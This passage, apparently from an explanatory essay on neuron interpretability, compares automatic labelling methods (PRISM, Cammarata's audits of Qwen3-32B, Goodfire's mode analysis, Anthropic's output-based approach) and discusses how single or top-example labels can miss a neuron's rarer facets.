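|---|---|---|
| PRISM's labels | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Labels written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
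| Labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single labels that GPT-4 wrote for Bills and colleagues scored 0.64 on the same test. Comparing this with PRISM's 0.85 exaggerates the advantage of having five labels, because 0.85 is the score of the best of the five. Labels that belong to other neurons reach 0.65 when scored the same way. It is fairer to compare each method with its own baseline: PRISM's best label beats the other neurons' labels by 0.20, while the single label beats guessing by 0.14.

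PRISM's five labels for a neuron are, on average, about as accurate as the older method's single label. That is a respectable result, since the older method never wrote four of the five. But the test only checks whether texts that fit a label activate the neuron, not whether the five labels together cover all the texts that activate it.

For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of five labels also beat a different single-label method, by 0.71 to 0.55. For sparse autoencoder features, the advantage disappeared. Both methods scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small, and on Gemma the best of five scored 0.54 against 0.58 for the single label. The five labels for a feature also resembled each other most on Gemma. We would expect this if these features have fewer facets than neurons, but with scores so close to 0.5, the labels may simply be poor.

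One of the co-authors also labelled the clusters for six units without seeing the machine's labels, and rated how mixed each unit seemed. These ratings correlated highly with an automatic measure of how different the five labels are. The test was very small, though, and the program had already sorted the texts into clusters, so the co-author didn't have to find the facets before naming them.

Ana's task is harder because her texts are in one list and she gives one answer. None of Geva's students, Mu and Andreas, or PRISM's co-author tested how such an answer compares with a known set of facets. A researcher could do this by adding together the activations of two units whose labels have already passed strict tests. The facets of the total would be known in advance, so the researcher could count how often raters named both, one or neither.

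### The case that most neurons have one main job

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that units with unrelated triggers are much rarer than most researchers think. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. That project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

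The new figures come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can have strong positive or negative activations, so the audits treat the two directions separately and call each one a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do one main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots connected to it. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

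An automatic tool made at least some of the judgments, and people checked some of its results. For a neuron that responds to the Titanic, the tool reported several unrelated functions. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding words.

Cammarata also explains why a neuron with one function can seem to have several. During training, a neuron's range can spread from one trigger to a neighbouring one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the first and last triggers would see no connection.

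The best-known polysemantic neuron, an Inception V1 unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, may be a case like the unit that responded to vertical rails. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. A label like "cats and cars" could therefore be a complete list and still miss what the neuron detects.

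Other researchers are less convinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

The 90% figure also depends, as Cammarata admits, on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what one counts as "one thing". At weaker activations, the Titanic neuron also responds to other voyages and steam engines, and auditors could disagree about whether these are offshoots of one job or three facets. In image networks, people found learned directions easier to recognise than the neurons from which Colin and colleagues had derived them, which suggests that some mixing is real.

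*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic companion paper from Goodfire, studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers grouped each neuron's activations by the parts of the network that cause them and the parts that use them, instead of by the subject of the text, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The researchers also state that some neurons are polysemantic.

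AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is far better than people expected of neurons in 2023, but a description could reach this score while omitting a sizeable trigger. Suppose half the passages in such a test activate the neuron, and a description is perfect except that it omits a trigger responsible for 10% of those activating passages. The second model would then misclassify only 5% of all the passages, for an accuracy of 95%. An appendix to the paper discusses a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" trigger, which a description could omit with little effect on its score.

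### Do the missing facets matter?

Tigges and colleagues give good evidence that weak activations have little effect on the network. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step, the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Leaving a facet below the cut-off out of the label therefore matters little if the network hardly uses that facet.

The reply works less well for smaller models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Goodfire's model needed to keep 12% of its active neurons when all of them were ranked together, but the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%. This tests how many neurons a model needs, not how many jobs each neuron has. The same group plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

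Even in Goodfire's model, an activation can matter when it is too weak to be a top example. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In the invented collection of a million sentences, about 95% of the sentences about renting are above the 97th percentile, but Ana would have to read hundreds of top examples before she could expect to see one of them.

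### What a neuron adds to the output

Anthropic's researchers shifted from asking what excites a neuron to asking what it does when excited. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron has a list of numbers that stays the same whatever excites the neuron. The neuron multiplies this list by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use.

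Geva and colleagues had already studied these lists by converting each one into a ranking of possible next words. For one neuron in layer 15, the top-ranked word was "each", and "each" was the next word in 68% of the neuron's top 50 texts. But even in the later layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest text for only about 3.5% of neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a newer tool to translate the lists into concepts. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

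One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two triggers are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the same output in both cases. An existing automatic label, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John.

Labels can miss facets even if the 1% figure is right, because the figure counts concepts in the output and labels usually describe triggers. The figure does suggest that some apparent facets are different triggers for the same effect. If Ana's unit made the word "owner" more likely, for instance, its response to both boats and tenancy agreements would make sense. But to predict its activations, she would still need to know about both kinds of sentence, which she couldn't learn from the label "contributes 'owner'".

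"One main job" leaves the same gap. A pole that responds to boats nine times out of ten and to renting the tenth time could count among Cammarata's 90%, especially if the two turned out to be related. There would still be a 35% chance that none of Ana's ten examples involved renting. "Boats" is a fair label if she uses it to summarize what the unit mostly does, but it would be risky to assume that a strong activation always means a boat.

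Counting poles separately also hides a systematic omission. If each pole has one main function, a neuron can have two, and a list of its highest activations shows only the positive one. The neuron for "John" has its important activations at the negative end, so a rater who labelled it from its top examples would miss them.
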